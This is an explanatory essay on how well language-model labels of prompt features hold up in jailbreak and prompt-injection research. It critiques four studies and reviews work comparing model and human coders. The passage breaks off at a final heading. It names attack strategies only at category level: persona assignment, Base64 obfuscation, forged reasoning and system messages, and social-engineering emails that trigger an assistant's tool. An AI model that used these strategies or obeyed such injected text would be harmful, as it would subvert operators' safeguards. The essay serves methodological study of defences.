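# How valid are language-model labels of prompt features in safety research?

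## What is being measured when a model labels a prompt?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, which is text someone gives it. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get around those refusals. A prompt injection is text that diverts a model from the task its operator set. In the indirect form, the model encounters this text in a web page, a file or a tool's output while working. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), written for the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, treats the jailbreak as a special case of prompt injection in which the aim is to evade safety policy.

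Safety researchers want to know which features of prompts are associated with successful attacks on a model. They usually collect prompts, often thousands of them, and have a language model (the labelling model) read each one and record features such as a polite tone, an assigned persona or a passage of encoded text. The researchers then relate those features to the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve their goal against the target model, the one under attack. They might find, for example, that prompts that assign a persona succeed more often than prompts that don't.

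The finding depends on accurate labels. If the labelling model marked the wrong prompts, the comparison is about some group other than persona prompts, and readers cannot tell this from the success rates alone.

Social scientists met this problem long before language models, in content analysis, the practice of coding texts by written rules. The coder is the person or model that applies the rules, and the codebook contains the definitions, examples and decision rules the coder follows. In his textbook *Content Analysis*, the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff argues that readers bring meaning to a text rather than extract content already in it. Analysts therefore have to explain how they reached their readings, in enough detail for a critic to repeat the work. He applies the same demand to software, which he says takes part in an analysis much as human coders do, and he already worried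 that its workings were hard to retrace.

A study of "manipulative tone" in attack prompts might be about tone as a person would hear it or about whatever in the wording affects the target model, and the two could differ. A labelling model's answer measures neither directly, so researchers have to argue that it is a good proxy for the one they want to study.

### From a concept to a label

In *Measurement Validity*, the political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001) distinguish four levels in measuring a concept. The first is the background concept, which includes all the meanings people attach to a word. The second is the systematized concept, the definition a researcher adopts (called the construct in psychological testing). The third is the indicators, the procedure for scoring cases, and the fourth is the scores themselves. They had concepts like democracy in mind, but the same levels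 apply to labeling a prompt feature such as "assigns a persona", and a different kind of error can occur at each.

As a background concept, "persona" is loose. It might cover a user telling a model to answer as a pirate captain, asking for a dialogue in which one speaker is a chemist, opening with "you are a careful translator" (as many harmless prompts do), or claiming to be a nurse. None of these uses is mistaken, but two studies of personas can pick different parts of this range and reach largely unrelated results, even if every label in both is correct.

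Suppose a study defines a persona prompt as one that instructs the target model to speak or act as a particular character or kind of person. This definition excludes the dialogue and the nurse. Adcock and Collier would separate disputes over the definition from measurement validity, which is whether the scores capture the definition once it is chosen. The definition still affects what the study can find. Maple and colleagues, for example, class the adoption of an *unrestricted* persona as a direct jailbreak, along with commands to ignore earlier instructions. That category suits a benchmark that sorts attacks by how they get past safeguards, but it would be a poor fit for a study of personas because an unrestricted persona combines a character with permission to break the rules, and either might make the attack succeed.

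The next step is to turn the definition into a codebook rule. For example, the coder might mark "yes" if the prompt tells the model who to be, and "no" if only the user claims an identity or if a character appears in a story but the model is not told to answer as that character. When the coder is a language model, the indicator is the whole instruction text, and arguably also the model version and its settings, since changing any of them can change the labels. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, built such instructions from seven components: a role for the coder, a definition of the topic, a description of the study and its data, a definition of the category, classification rules, the wording of the labels, and a request to reason step by step.

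Coders disagree more when a labeling rule lacks detail. In one task, on an adversary's domestic politics, three human coders using a sparse codebook reached an agreement of about 0.27, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement rose to 0.64 with a codebook that had clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. The gain is large, though practice may explain part of it because the coders were reading the same texts a second time.

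Rules can also fail because of how the label set is structured. Maple and colleagues require every prompt to fall into exactly one category, according to its dominant mechanism, and they ask for inclusion and exclusion cues so that independent annotators reach the same answer. They reason, soundly, that when categories overlap, annotators agree less and the counts shift from one release of a benchmark to the next. But a prompt that assigns a persona and also hides its request in an encoding then gets only one label. If that label is "encoding", the prompt is put in the non-persona group even though it assigns a persona. (Their scheme leaves out combinations in which no mechanism clearly dominates.) A study estimating what personas contribute therefore needs a separate yes-or-no label for each feature.

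Scores can be wrong even when the rule is good, because the coder can misapply it. It may miss a persona in the last line of a long prompt, or mark a persona as present in every prompt that begins with "you are". The prompts being labeled are also attacks written to steer whatever model reads them, a hazard that ordinary content analysis doesn't face.

Even perfect labels would not establish the statistical claim. It lies beyond the four levels, and Adcock and Collier treat the validity of causal inference as a separate topic. Persona prompts may be longer and more elaborate than the rest. The collection may also be lopsided. Maple and colleagues warn that widely publicised styles, including role-play templates and persona-based overrides, tend to dominate informal collections. They also report that the accuracy of automated judges of success varies with the type of attack, so errors in the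 measured outcome may depend on the feature under study.

Researchers also work upward through the levels, revisiting the rule, and sometimes the definition, when scores look odd. This is normal and healthy, as long as the published codebook is the one that produced the published labels.

### Manifest and latent features

Krippendorff quotes a 1961 dictionary entry that defined content analysis as the study of "manifest and latent content". A coder can read a manifest feature off the surface of the text but has to interpret the text to label a latent one. The distinction implies that meaning is contained in the text, a metaphor Krippendorff rejects, but it is still useful for describing how much interpretation a label requires.

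Length is one of the most manifest features of a prompt, and a few lines of code can count characters better than any language model. Base64, a scheme that rewrites data as a run of letters, digits and a few symbols, is nearly as easy to detect. A program can try to decode a string and check whether the result is readable text. Someone still has to write a decision rule, because the English word "test" is also a valid Base64 string. A sensible rule would set a minimum length and require that the decoded text make sense.

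Manipulative tone is a latent feature, so coders must judge whether flattery is manipulative or just polite, and whether urgent language applies pressure or just reports a deadline. Careful readers will disagree about some prompts under any codebook.

The writer's intent is even harder to label. Maple and colleagues define a jailbreak partly by this intent, yet a security tester and a criminal can send identical prompts. A labeller who sees only the prompt can judge its apparent purpose, but the actual purpose depends on facts about the sender that the text may not contain, and a better labelling model won't supply them. When Maple and colleagues sort attacks into categories, they avoid this problem by classifying how a prompt manipulates the model rather than what the attacker intends.

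"Assigns a persona" falls between Base64 and tone in how directly it can be read from the text. Many cases, though not all, are explicit enough for a keyword search, so researchers are always tempted to turn the latent feature into a manifest one. According to Nakamura and colleagues, a rule such as counting a keyword is trivially easy to replicate but usually sacrifices validity, while more holistic judgement is more valid but depends more on the individual reader.

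### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent coding gives the same labels. Validity is the degree to which the labels capture the construct and support the conclusions drawn from them. A search for the phrase "act as" returns identical results on every run, so it is perfectly reliable. But it is a poor measure of persona assignment, because it misses "answer in the voice of a retired judge" and wrongly matches "this file will act as a backup".

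Adcock and Collier link reliability and validity to two kinds of error. Random error makes repeated measurements inconsistent, and methodologists conventionally treat it as a problem of reliability. Systematic error, or bias, runs in a consistent direction. They note that scholars disagree about whether very noisy scores can be valid. Some accept them if they are right on average, while others consider reliability necessary for validity, but neither side considers it sufficient.

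Researchers who label prompts with a model can easily test the wrong kind of reliability. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, distinguish stability, reproducibility and accuracy, and regard reproducibility as the strongest kind that researchers can feasibly test. Running the same model twice on the same prompts tests stability, which is whether one coder gives the same labels each time. Reproducibility requires different coders who work independently from the same instructions on a random or nearly random sample of the material. Other researchers should also be able to find similar coders elsewhere. By this standard, a codebook's author is a doubtful choice of coder, because the author knows things about the category that the codebook leaves out.

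Adcock and Collier counted 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity". They side with the view in psychological testing that these adjectives refer to different kinds of evidence for one property. Three of these kinds of evidence matter most for prompt labels.

A codebook has *content validity* if it covers everything the definition covers and nothing more. If its only examples of a persona are famous fictional characters, it may leave out occupations, which the definition includes. If it counts the user's claim to be a nurse as a persona, it includes something the definition excludes. Researchers check content validity by reading and argument.

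*Criterion validity* is the extent to which labels match a more direct measure of the same thing, called the criterion. The usual criterion is a set of reference labels, normally from people, so the check is only as good as their labels. Some features have a better criterion. Researchers who insert a persona instruction into half of a set of prompts know which half has it, and a decoder can usually show whether a prompt contains Base64. For manipulative tone, careful human reading is the best criterion available.

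*Construct validity*, in one of its narrower senses, is whether the labels behave as they should if they measure the construct. For a prompt labeled "yes" for a persona, deleting only the persona instruction should change the label to "no", while rewording the request more politely should leave it unchanged. Persona labels from two different codebooks should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with prompt length. Researchers can't use a link between personas and attack success as proof that the labels are good and then present the same link as a discovery.

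### What the agreement figures mean

Most checks on a labelling model compare its labels with a person's. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts, a human coder finds a persona in 50, the model finds one in 60, and both find one in the same 30.

| | Model: persona | Model: no persona | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: persona** | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **Human: no persona** | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| **Total** | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

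Percentage agreement is the share of prompts on which the two labels match, which here is (30 + 920) / 1,000, or 95%. In 920 of the 950 matches, neither coder found a persona, and a model that never used the persona label would also score 95%.

Chance-corrected measures deal with this by asking how much agreement the label frequencies alone would produce. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

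where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected if the two coders' labels were statistically independent. If the model had scattered its 60 positives at random, about 3 would have landed on the human's 50, and both coders would have said "no" to about 893 prompts. So P_e is 0.896, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or about 0.52. The coders achieved roughly half of the agreement that was available beyond chance. The model that never says "persona" gets a kappa of exactly zero.

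Kappa is low here largely because the feature is rare. If each coder had marked the feature in 500 prompts, the same 95% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90. The same pattern appears in four of the 14 political-science tasks that Nakamura and colleagues replicated. In those four, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and human coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts, but chance-corrected agreement stayed below 0.45. They add that in such cases, with samples of 100 texts, changing a single label can move the chance-corrected figure a great deal.

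Their figure was Krippendorff's alpha, which starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a shorter formula for two coders and a yes-or-no label. In this example, the coders together give 2,000 labels, 110 "yes" and 1,890 "no", and they disagree on 50 prompts. Alpha is therefore 1 − (1,999 × 50) / (110 × 1,890), which is again about 0.52.

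Kappa and alpha are nearly equal here because the two coders used the label about equally often. They differ more when one coder uses it much more often than the other. If the model had marked 200 prompts, including all 50 that the human marked, kappa would be about 0.35 and alpha about 0.31. Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa because its baseline depends on how often each coder uses the label, so a systematic difference between coders can raise the score when it should count as unreliability. The gap is small in this example, and a reader would draw much the same conclusion from either figure.

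Alpha's practical advantages are probably more important. It works with any number of coders, with missing labels and with ordered scales. Hayes and Krippendorff illustrate it with five people who rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-step scale, from a candidate being a sure loser to a likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when the calculation treated the steps as ordered and 0.48 when it treated them as unrelated categories, because most disagreements were only one step apart. Researchers who rate prompts from "not manipulative" to "highly manipulative" face the same choice and should report which version they used.

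Hayes and Krippendorff call 0.76 a modest degree of reliability. They also dismiss the common test of whether agreement is significantly better than chance, because data that people intend to rely on should be close to perfect, and beating chance is a very low standard. The 0.52 in the example would easily pass this test.

None of these coefficients shows which way the errors run. For that, researchers treat the human's labels as the reference and calculate three other quantities:

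- **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the model labels as such: 30 of 50, or 60%. The model missed 40% of the persona prompts.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-cases that it labels as such: 920 of 950, or about 97%.
- **Precision** is the share of its positive labels that are true: 30 of 60. Half are wrong.

"Wrong" here means only that the human disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a mismatch can also mean that the human erred, or that the text and the rule allow both readings. Some of the model's 30 extra personas might be judged correct if they were checked again.

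Precision also depends heavily on how common the feature is. If half of the 1,000 prompts contained a persona, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, precision would rise from 50% to about 95%. Researchers who check their labelling model on a sample deliberately chosen to contain many persona prompts may therefore report a higher precision than the model achieves on the full collection. This is one practical reason for the random sample that Hayes and Krippendorff ask for.

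Reporting only the total would hide most of these errors. The model labels 6% of the prompts as assigning a persona, close to the human's 5%, because its false alarms and misses largely cancel out. That might be accurate enough for estimating how common personas are. But comparing success rates requires the right prompts in each group, and by the human's reading, half of the prompts in the model's persona group don't belong there.

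## How do published safety studies label prompts, and what checks do they report?

Four recent studies, two on jailbreaks and two on prompt injection, label attack prompts from datasets of 35,000 to about 272,000 attacks. They vary widely in how much they report about which text the model labelled, which rules it followed and how often people agreed with its labels.

### One decision, hundreds of labels

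In *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied which features of a prompt cause a jailbreak. They combined 100 jailbreak templates, which are reusable texts with a slot for a harmful request, with 50 such requests to make 5,000 prompts. They tried each prompt on seven models, for a total of 35,000 attempts, and recorded 37 features for every attempt. The features include the template's length, the number of steps in the task, a commanding tone and whether the prompt assigns an idealised "positive character".

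Ordinary code computed the structural features, such as length. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was also one of the seven target models, labelled the semantic and stylistic ones. Pan and colleagues used the labels to train Causal Analyst, a system that estimates a graph of which features affect one another and the response. They name "positive character" and "number of task steps" as direct causes of harmful answers, and they used the results to build an attack tool and a defence.

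The 35,000 rows contain at most 5,000 distinct texts to label, because all seven models received the same prompts. For some features there are only 100. For example, the published code computes lexical richness (the number of different words divided by the total) on each template with its slot still empty, so all 350 attempts made with a template share one value.

It is unclear whether GPT-4o labelled the tone of the bare templates or the finished prompts. The labelling prompt has a space for a "User Instruction", and Pan and colleagues don't specify which they put there. If they used the templates, GPT-4o made only 100 decisions about tone, and each wrong one put 350 wrong labels in the data. The labels would also have been easy to check, since one person could read all 100 templates in a day or two.

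*The Art of the Jailbreak*, by Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026), copies labels in the same way on a larger scale. It rewrote 125 harmful requests, called seeds, using 912 sets of tactics, such as role-play or a false context, to produce 114,000 prompts. Six small open models voted on which of 14 categories, such as phishing or malware, each seed belonged to, and every prompt was given its seed's category.

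The rewritten prompts can reasonably inherit their category labels, because the category describes the request's purpose, which the rewriting is supposed to preserve. But all 114,000 labels come from 125 decisions, so one mistake mislabels 912 prompts.

### Definitions that the labelling prompt leaves out

Pan and colleagues publish a short definition of each feature. They define "command tone" as the use of imperative sentence structures and "request tone" as polite or hortative language. Their appendix includes one of the GPT-4o labelling prompts, the one for tone, which contains neither definition. GPT-4o has to judge whether the instruction has a commanding or a requesting tone and answer 1 or 0 for each, with no analysis. The other labelling prompts are in an online code repository.

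The omission could change the labels. "Please translate this sentence" is grammatically imperative, so it has a command tone under the published definition, but few people would call it commanding. In Adcock and Collier's terms, the indicator no longer matches the systematized concept. A reader who sees "command tone" in the causal graph can't tell whether it means imperative grammar or forceful wording.

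Pan and colleagues describe their human check only as "manual sampling and verification to ensure quality". They give no sample size, number of coders, agreement figure or error rate. The phrase appears where the paper introduces the complete dataset, which also includes a language model's classification of each response, so the check may have covered the feature labels, the response classifications or both.

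They did test the causal graph by training a second copy of the system on data in which they had shuffled the link between features and responses. The graph shrank from 213 connections to 78, and the system's F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) for predicting responses fell from 0.81 to 0.66. This is decent evidence that the labels carry information about the outcomes, but it doesn't test whether the labels match their definitions. If GPT-4o had marked "positive character" mainly in long, elaborate prompts, and such prompts succeeded more often, the system trained on the real data would still have predicted responses better, but the graph would have attributed the success to the wrong feature.

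### A codebook written mostly by models

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used models to derive categories from the data, whereas Pan and colleagues chose their features in advance. The data came from a public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models acting as agents. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded.

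The labelling had five steps:

1. Google's Gemini 3 Flash tagged each attack with up to eight strategies, in its own words. This produced more than 150,000 tags with descriptions.
2. Another model converted the descriptions into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and an algorithm sorted these into nearly 1,000 clusters.
3. Gemini 3 Flash received ten random tags from each cluster and wrote a name and description for it.
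4. Gemini 3 Pro condensed the cluster descriptions into a short list, which the researchers inspected and edited down to 27 strategies.
5. The researchers assigned the 27 strategies back to all the attempts, about four per attempt, and ranked the strategies by attack success rate.

People took part in the fourth step. They could judge from the list whether the strategies were sensible and distinct, which is evidence of content validity. The list could not show them whether a given attempt uses the strategies assigned to it. The fifth step, which produces the numbers in the ranking, is the least documented. Dziemian and colleagues don't name the model or method that made the final assignments, and they report no check of those assignments in the main text or the appendix.

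The strategies are also hard to distinguish. "Fake LLM system prompt" means formatting that imitates a system message, and "fake syntax and delimiters" means markup that seems to open or close a section of the conversation. A forged system message often needs forged markup, so a coder could reasonably choose either strategy or both. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge minor overlap, but their published descriptions of the strategies are only a sentence or two each and mostly lack rules for borderline cases.

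"Fake chain of thought" (inserting forged reasoning steps) ranks first, with a success rate of 4.3% over 13,878 attempts, and "emotional manipulation" ranks last, at 1.6% over 1,152. Of the 27 strategies, 24 have rates between 3.0% and 4.3%, so modest labelling errors could reorder much of the list.

The unit has to be inferred from the counts. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. They made 272,000 attempts and submitted 67,634. The ranking's counts are headed "submissions", but they add up to about 1.09 million, or four per attempt, so the ranking includes attempts that nobody submitted. The first step may have covered only submissions, because Dziemian and colleagues describe tagging every submission, and 150,000 tags would be fewer than one per attempt. If so, the strategies reflect attacks that participants thought worth submitting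 after seeing the agent's response, and they may fit the abandoned attempts less well.

Labelling errors are harder to average out when many prompts are similar. The 50 most active participants account for roughly 88% of the activity, and Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates. If the labelling model misread a template that one prolific participant reused, the same mistake could recur across thousands of slightly different attempts. The researchers warn that participants who reuse one strategy bias the distribution, but they kept these repeats because they saw no clearly right way to remove them.

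### What 198 correct labels out of 200 can show

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports the most reassuring figure of the four. The researchers ran a contest in which 839 participants wrote emails intended to make an AI email assistant send an unauthorised message, and published 208,095 distinct emails. Some of these can be labelled without a model. In 29,011 cases the assistant called its email-sending tool even though the user had only asked about existing emails, which is good evidence that the email was an attack.

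Other emails may have been failed attacks or harmless tests of the system. A language model labelled these, recording whether each email was an attack attempt, what strategy it used and the model's reason for its answer. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe the labelled set as about 130,000 emails and offer it for analysing how defences fail. But their appendix lists 120,456 attacks, 37,707 unclear cases and 11,952 emails that are not attacks, or about 170,000 in total.

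The researchers reviewed 200 labelled emails by hand and judged the model correct on 198, or 99%. They don't describe how they chose the sample. If it was random, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true accuracy runs from about 96% to 99.7%.

Both errors found in the review were missed attacks. The model had labelled the emails "not an attack" although they contained very indirect attempts to trigger the tool. The paper does not report how many of the 200 emails had that label. If the sample had the same mix as the appendix counts, it would have been about 14. Two errors in 14 is a rate of 14%, with a confidence interval from about 4% to 40%. The model could therefore be 99% accurate overall and still be wrong fairly often when it labels an email "not an attack". Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that the "unclear" and "not an attack" groups may still contain attacks.

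Abdelnabi and colleagues give no separate result for the strategy label. The reviewers may have checked it too, but the two reported errors concern only whether the email was an attack. The label matters because Abdelnabi and colleagues present the collection as the first dataset of prompt injections in the style of social engineering, meaning emails that a person would take for ordinary messages, and readers have to rely on the label to separate those emails from the rest.

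Unlike Dziemian and colleagues, they print the full labelling instructions, which show why the strategy needs its own check. The model must answer "True" for an email that openly addresses the assistant or hides its text, "False" for one unrelated to triggering the tool, and "Unclear" for social engineering, even though the instructions count social engineering as an attack. "Unclear" can therefore mean either that the email uses social engineering or that the model was unsure, so a reviewer could rarely call it wrong.

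The strategy field similarly offers three labels (direct instructions, obfuscation and social engineering) with little guidance on choosing between them. In one published example, the model decoded a Base64 email and wrote that it contained direct instructions and that the encoding was a form of obfuscation. Both statements are right, but the field seems to require a single answer.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also report that an "LLM judge" detected 99.4% of the tool-triggering attacks in the contest's first phase. This figure does not validate the labels, because the judge was one of the contest's defences and used a different prompt from the labelling model. Running the labelling model on the same emails would be a good test, because it would estimate the model's sensitivity without relying on human opinion, at least for attacks that work.

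The same team had another model, GPT-5.4, derive 12 families of attack technique from successful emails. They state that they did not verify this taxonomy by hand or label the dataset with it. They used it only to generate new test attacks, where a poor category matters less.

### Why a vote among models is weak evidence

Hossain and colleagues used the label that most of their six models chose. Voting can improve accuracy only to the extent that the voters make different mistakes. If five coders each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If they all err on the same prompts, the majority is right only 80% of the time, even though the coders always agree.

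There are good reasons to expect these six models to make the same mistakes. Two share the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and two others were made by Mistral. All six used the same list of categories and examples, so a poorly defined category could cause errors in all of them. Hossain and colleagues concede that shared training data may produce correlated biases.

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for more than two coders. The overall value was 0.053, barely above chance. They attribute this to the number of categories and a conservative calculation method, and give more weight to the values for individual categories, which range from 0.37 to 0.80.

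Those values are less reliable than they look. They measure each model's agreement with the majority label, which the same six models' votes produced, so some agreement is guaranteed. Some categories also contain very few distinct requests. Five of the six models each assigned about 912 prompts to "backdoor implantation", the number that a single seed generates, so the kappa of 0.80 for that category seems to be based on about one request.

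Hossain and colleagues also report a human audit, the most informative check in the four studies. Two experts categorised 300 prompts. At least five of the six models had agreed on half of these prompts, and only three had agreed on the other half. The experts agreed on 72.6% of the prompts. The models' vote matched one expert on 54.2% and the other on 64.8%. When the experts agreed, the vote matched them 71.1% of the time.

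Hossain and colleagues conclude from this last figure that unanimous agreement among the models is a reliable proxy for expert judgement. That doesn't follow, because the figure covers prompts on which the experts agreed, whether or not the models did. The paper doesn't report how the vote performed when the models were unanimous. The prompts on which the experts agreed were presumably easier, yet the vote still contradicted both experts on nearly three in ten of them.

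The results for single categories show how little the models' agreement reveals about accuracy:

| Category | Agreement among models (kappa) | Experts agreed with each other | Vote matched the experts, where they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keylogging | 0.80 | 100% | 100% |
| Remote code execution | 0.65 | 36.4% | 25.0% |
| USB-based attack | 0.65 | 97.2% | 0% |
| Exploit kit delivery | 0.48 | 86.7% | 35.9% |
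| Malware | 0.37 | 55.6% | 88.0% |

The models agreed least about malware, where the vote did fairly well. For USB attacks, they reached what Hossain and colleagues class as "substantial" agreement, but the vote was wrong every time according to the experts. These errors may come from only one or two bad decisions, because the models' counts suggest that the category contains one or two seed prompts, whose labels all the rewritten versions would have inherited. The published list of categories illustrates USB attacks with a request for advice on protective controls, and this example may have contributed to the errors if the models received it.

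The experts rarely agreed with each other about remote code execution either, so the category may be badly defined. When the experts agreed with each other about an exploit-kit prompt, the vote matched them only about a third of the time. This is more worrying for the study's conclusions, because exploit kits have the highest average score on its measure of attack quality, and the study uses such comparisons to suggest which attacks defenders should prioritise.

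Hossain and colleagues are also the only ones of the four to publish agreement for each category, which lets readers find these problems. However, their audit covers the purpose of the request, not the tactics used to disguise it. Those tactics are closer to the prompt features that most jailbreak studies examine.

| Study | What the models labelled | Published rules | Reported human check | Not reported |
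|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Semantic features of 100 templates or 5,000 prompts | Short definitions; one labelling prompt in the paper, the rest online | "Manual sampling and verification" | Unit for tone, sample size, coders, agreement |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Strategies in about 272,000 attempts | Names and descriptions of 27 strategies | Inspection of the strategy list | Method of final assignment, any check of it |
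| Abdelnabi and colleagues | Attack status and strategy of at least 130,000 emails | Full labelling prompt | 198 of 200 labels judged correct | Sampling method, number of negatives, separate result for strategy |
| Hossain and colleagues | Category of 125 seeds, copied to 114,000 prompts | Category definitions and examples | Two experts, 300 prompts, results by category | Accuracy of unanimous votes, chance-corrected agreement with experts |

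## How closely do models agree with human coders, and what does agreement prove?

Researchers who needed thousands of labels used to hire crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had crowd workers and ChatGPT label 6,183 tweets and news articles using the same codebooks. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost.

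The study counted a label as accurate if it matched the label from trained research assistants, and it measured accuracy only on texts where two assistants had agreed. It also reported "intercoder agreement" of 91% to 97% for ChatGPT, against 79% for the assistants. But the assistants' figure measures agreement between two people, while ChatGPT's measures agreement between two runs of the same model, which tests only stability. A model can be stable even on texts that people dispute. When Nakamura and colleagues ran Google's Gemma 3 27B ten times on such texts, its label changed on only 2% of them.

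ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo at the time, and newer models far outperform it. Studies from 2026 use stronger models and better designs, and some question whether human labels should be the standard.

### Models and people with the same instructions

Nakamura and colleagues compared coders without treating anyone's labels as correct. They took one yes-or-no label from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a text discusses taxes, and drew 100 texts per study at random. Three people and 13 models coded every text from the same written instructions. The people did not discuss hard cases, because that would have given them information the models lacked.

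The people agreed much more on some tasks than on others, so the researchers split the tasks into two groups of seven:

| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the people (alpha) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Agreement of models with people (alpha), excluding the weakest model | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models match one person when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
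| Models match one person when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Chance that two models differ when the people are unanimous | about 8% | about 9% |
| Chance that two models differ when the people are split | 25% | 24% |

Unlike the percentages, the alphas correct for chance agreement, so 0.61 and 89% can't be compared directly. Most models agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, and both kinds of agreement were lower on the same tasks.

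The human coders' agreement with one another varied widely across tasks. Their alpha was 0.87 on whether a campaign message attacks an opponent, but −0.02, no better than chance, on whether a parliamentary speech uses emotive rhetoric. The codebook defined emotive rhetoric as "Language eliciting emotional response beyond literal policy content". A study of manipulative tone in prompts could easily use a definition just as loose.

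To get the 89% and 66%, the researchers set aside one person's label for each text and compared the other two. They called the text clear if those two labels matched and ambiguous if they did not. Then they checked how often the models matched the label they had set aside, and repeated this for each person. If people and models only made occasional slips, scattered evenly over the texts, the models would match the third person about equally often whether or not the other two agreed. The large drop is good evidence that people and models have trouble with the same texts.

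When two of the three people disagree on a yes-or-no label, the third person's label decides the majority. The 66% is therefore also the rate at which models matched the majority on texts that people disagreed about, where random guessing would match it 50% of the time. On clear texts, the models came close to human performance. The study's counts imply that the third person matched the other two about 93% of the time on the more reliable tasks, four percentage points more than the models.

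Some of the difficulty came from the instructions. The more detailed codebook raised agreement between human coders on an adversary's domestic politics from about 0.27 to 0.64. It also helped most of the recent models, several of which reached 0.54 to 0.64 agreement with the human coders. But two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

The human benchmark in this study was probably low. The three coders were the authors, doctoral students in politics and public policy who had no training or practice round for the tasks. They concede that a trained team would probably have agreed more. Each task had only 100 texts, so results for single tasks are also imprecise. GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, helped draft the codebooks, which may have made the instructions easier for models to follow.

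The researchers ran two checks that partly answer these objections. First, they asked five specialists to code 20 texts each from their own field. Half were texts on which the models agreed most, and half were texts on which the models agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second, so expertise did not remove the difficulty in this small sample. Second, the researchers repeated the comparison with codebooks written by other scholars. In the two studies with several original coders, the best models agreed with those coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other.

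Here, too, the 165 crowd workers agreed less with the three people than the models did. Each worker coded 20 texts from one task. Their average alpha with the three people was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts.

### What an expert preferred without knowing the source

Agreement rates can't show who is right when a model and a person differ. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) asked an expert to judge who was right. Three people and five models coded 2,560 messages from conversations between schoolteachers and an AI teaching tool. The codebook had 72 codes for what the teacher wanted, such as grading or planning a lesson, and a message could receive several.

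The researchers measured overlap, which is the number of codes that both coders assigned to a message divided by the number that at least one of them assigned. Overlap averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model, so the models were clearly worse by the usual standard.

The expert, an education researcher with teaching experience, then saw pairs of code sets for the same message, in random order and without their sources, and chose the better set in each pair. The expert expressed a preference in 515 comparisons between a person's codes and a model's, and chose the person's in 51.5% of them.

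This near tie is an average over five models with very different results. Claude Opus 4.8 won 59% of its comparisons with people, Gemini 3.5 Flash 58%, GPT-5.5 49%, GPT-4o 40% and Claude Haiku 4.5 37%. With about 100 comparisons per model, only the results for GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 differ significantly from an even split. A different set of five models could have produced a clear win for either the models or the people.

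The low overlap between people and models may be partly due to how the people prepared. They had three rounds of calibration, in which they discussed borderline messages and agreed on conventions. The models received the codebook and the people's definitions but did not take part in those discussions. Nakamura and colleagues did not allow such discussions, and the gap between people and models in their study was small.

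Human coders can also score well on agreement because they share a mistaken reading of a code. For the code on English language skills, two people overlapped at 0.48, which is decent for this codebook. Yet the expert endorsed only 30% of the disputed cases where a person had applied the code, compared with 61% of those where a model had. Liu and colleagues conclude that the people had agreed on too narrow a reading.

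They used both kinds of evidence to suggest who should apply which code:

- Models could apply six codes with little oversight. For special education plans, for instance, people and models often agreed, and the expert endorsed 64% of disputed uses from each.
- Models seemed better than people at 12 codes, despite low agreement. For "inquiry and deep questions", the expert endorsed 65% of the models' disputed uses and 23% of the people's.
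- People were better at 15 codes, mostly ones that required inferring a purpose the teacher had not stated. For "tiered scaffolding", which means adapting support to pupils at different levels, the expert endorsed 86% of the people's disputed uses and 27% of the models'.
- For 16 codes, Liu and colleagues recommend triage, in which researchers accept a model's confident labels and send the rest to a person.

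Sending only a model's low-confidence labels to a person works only if the model's stated confidence predicts its agreement with people. Claude Opus's agreement with people rose from 17% at its lowest confidence to 83% at its highest. Gemini Flash's agreement barely changed between confidence scores of 0.5 and 0.9. GPT-4o never gave a score above 0.9, so a cut-off at that level would send all its labels to a person.

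The sorting of codes is tentative. The median code had only 18 disputed pairs. With 18 judgements, an endorsement rate of 61% is compatible with a true rate of about 36% to 83%. The sorting also depends on one expert, and Liu and colleagues accept that another might have sided with the human coders. An expert who liked fuller descriptions would have favoured coders who assigned more codes. The results are consistent with such a preference, since the three most successful models assigned more codes per message than people did, and GPT-4o, which usually lost, assigned no codes to 41% of messages.

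### Near-perfect agreement with a jury of models

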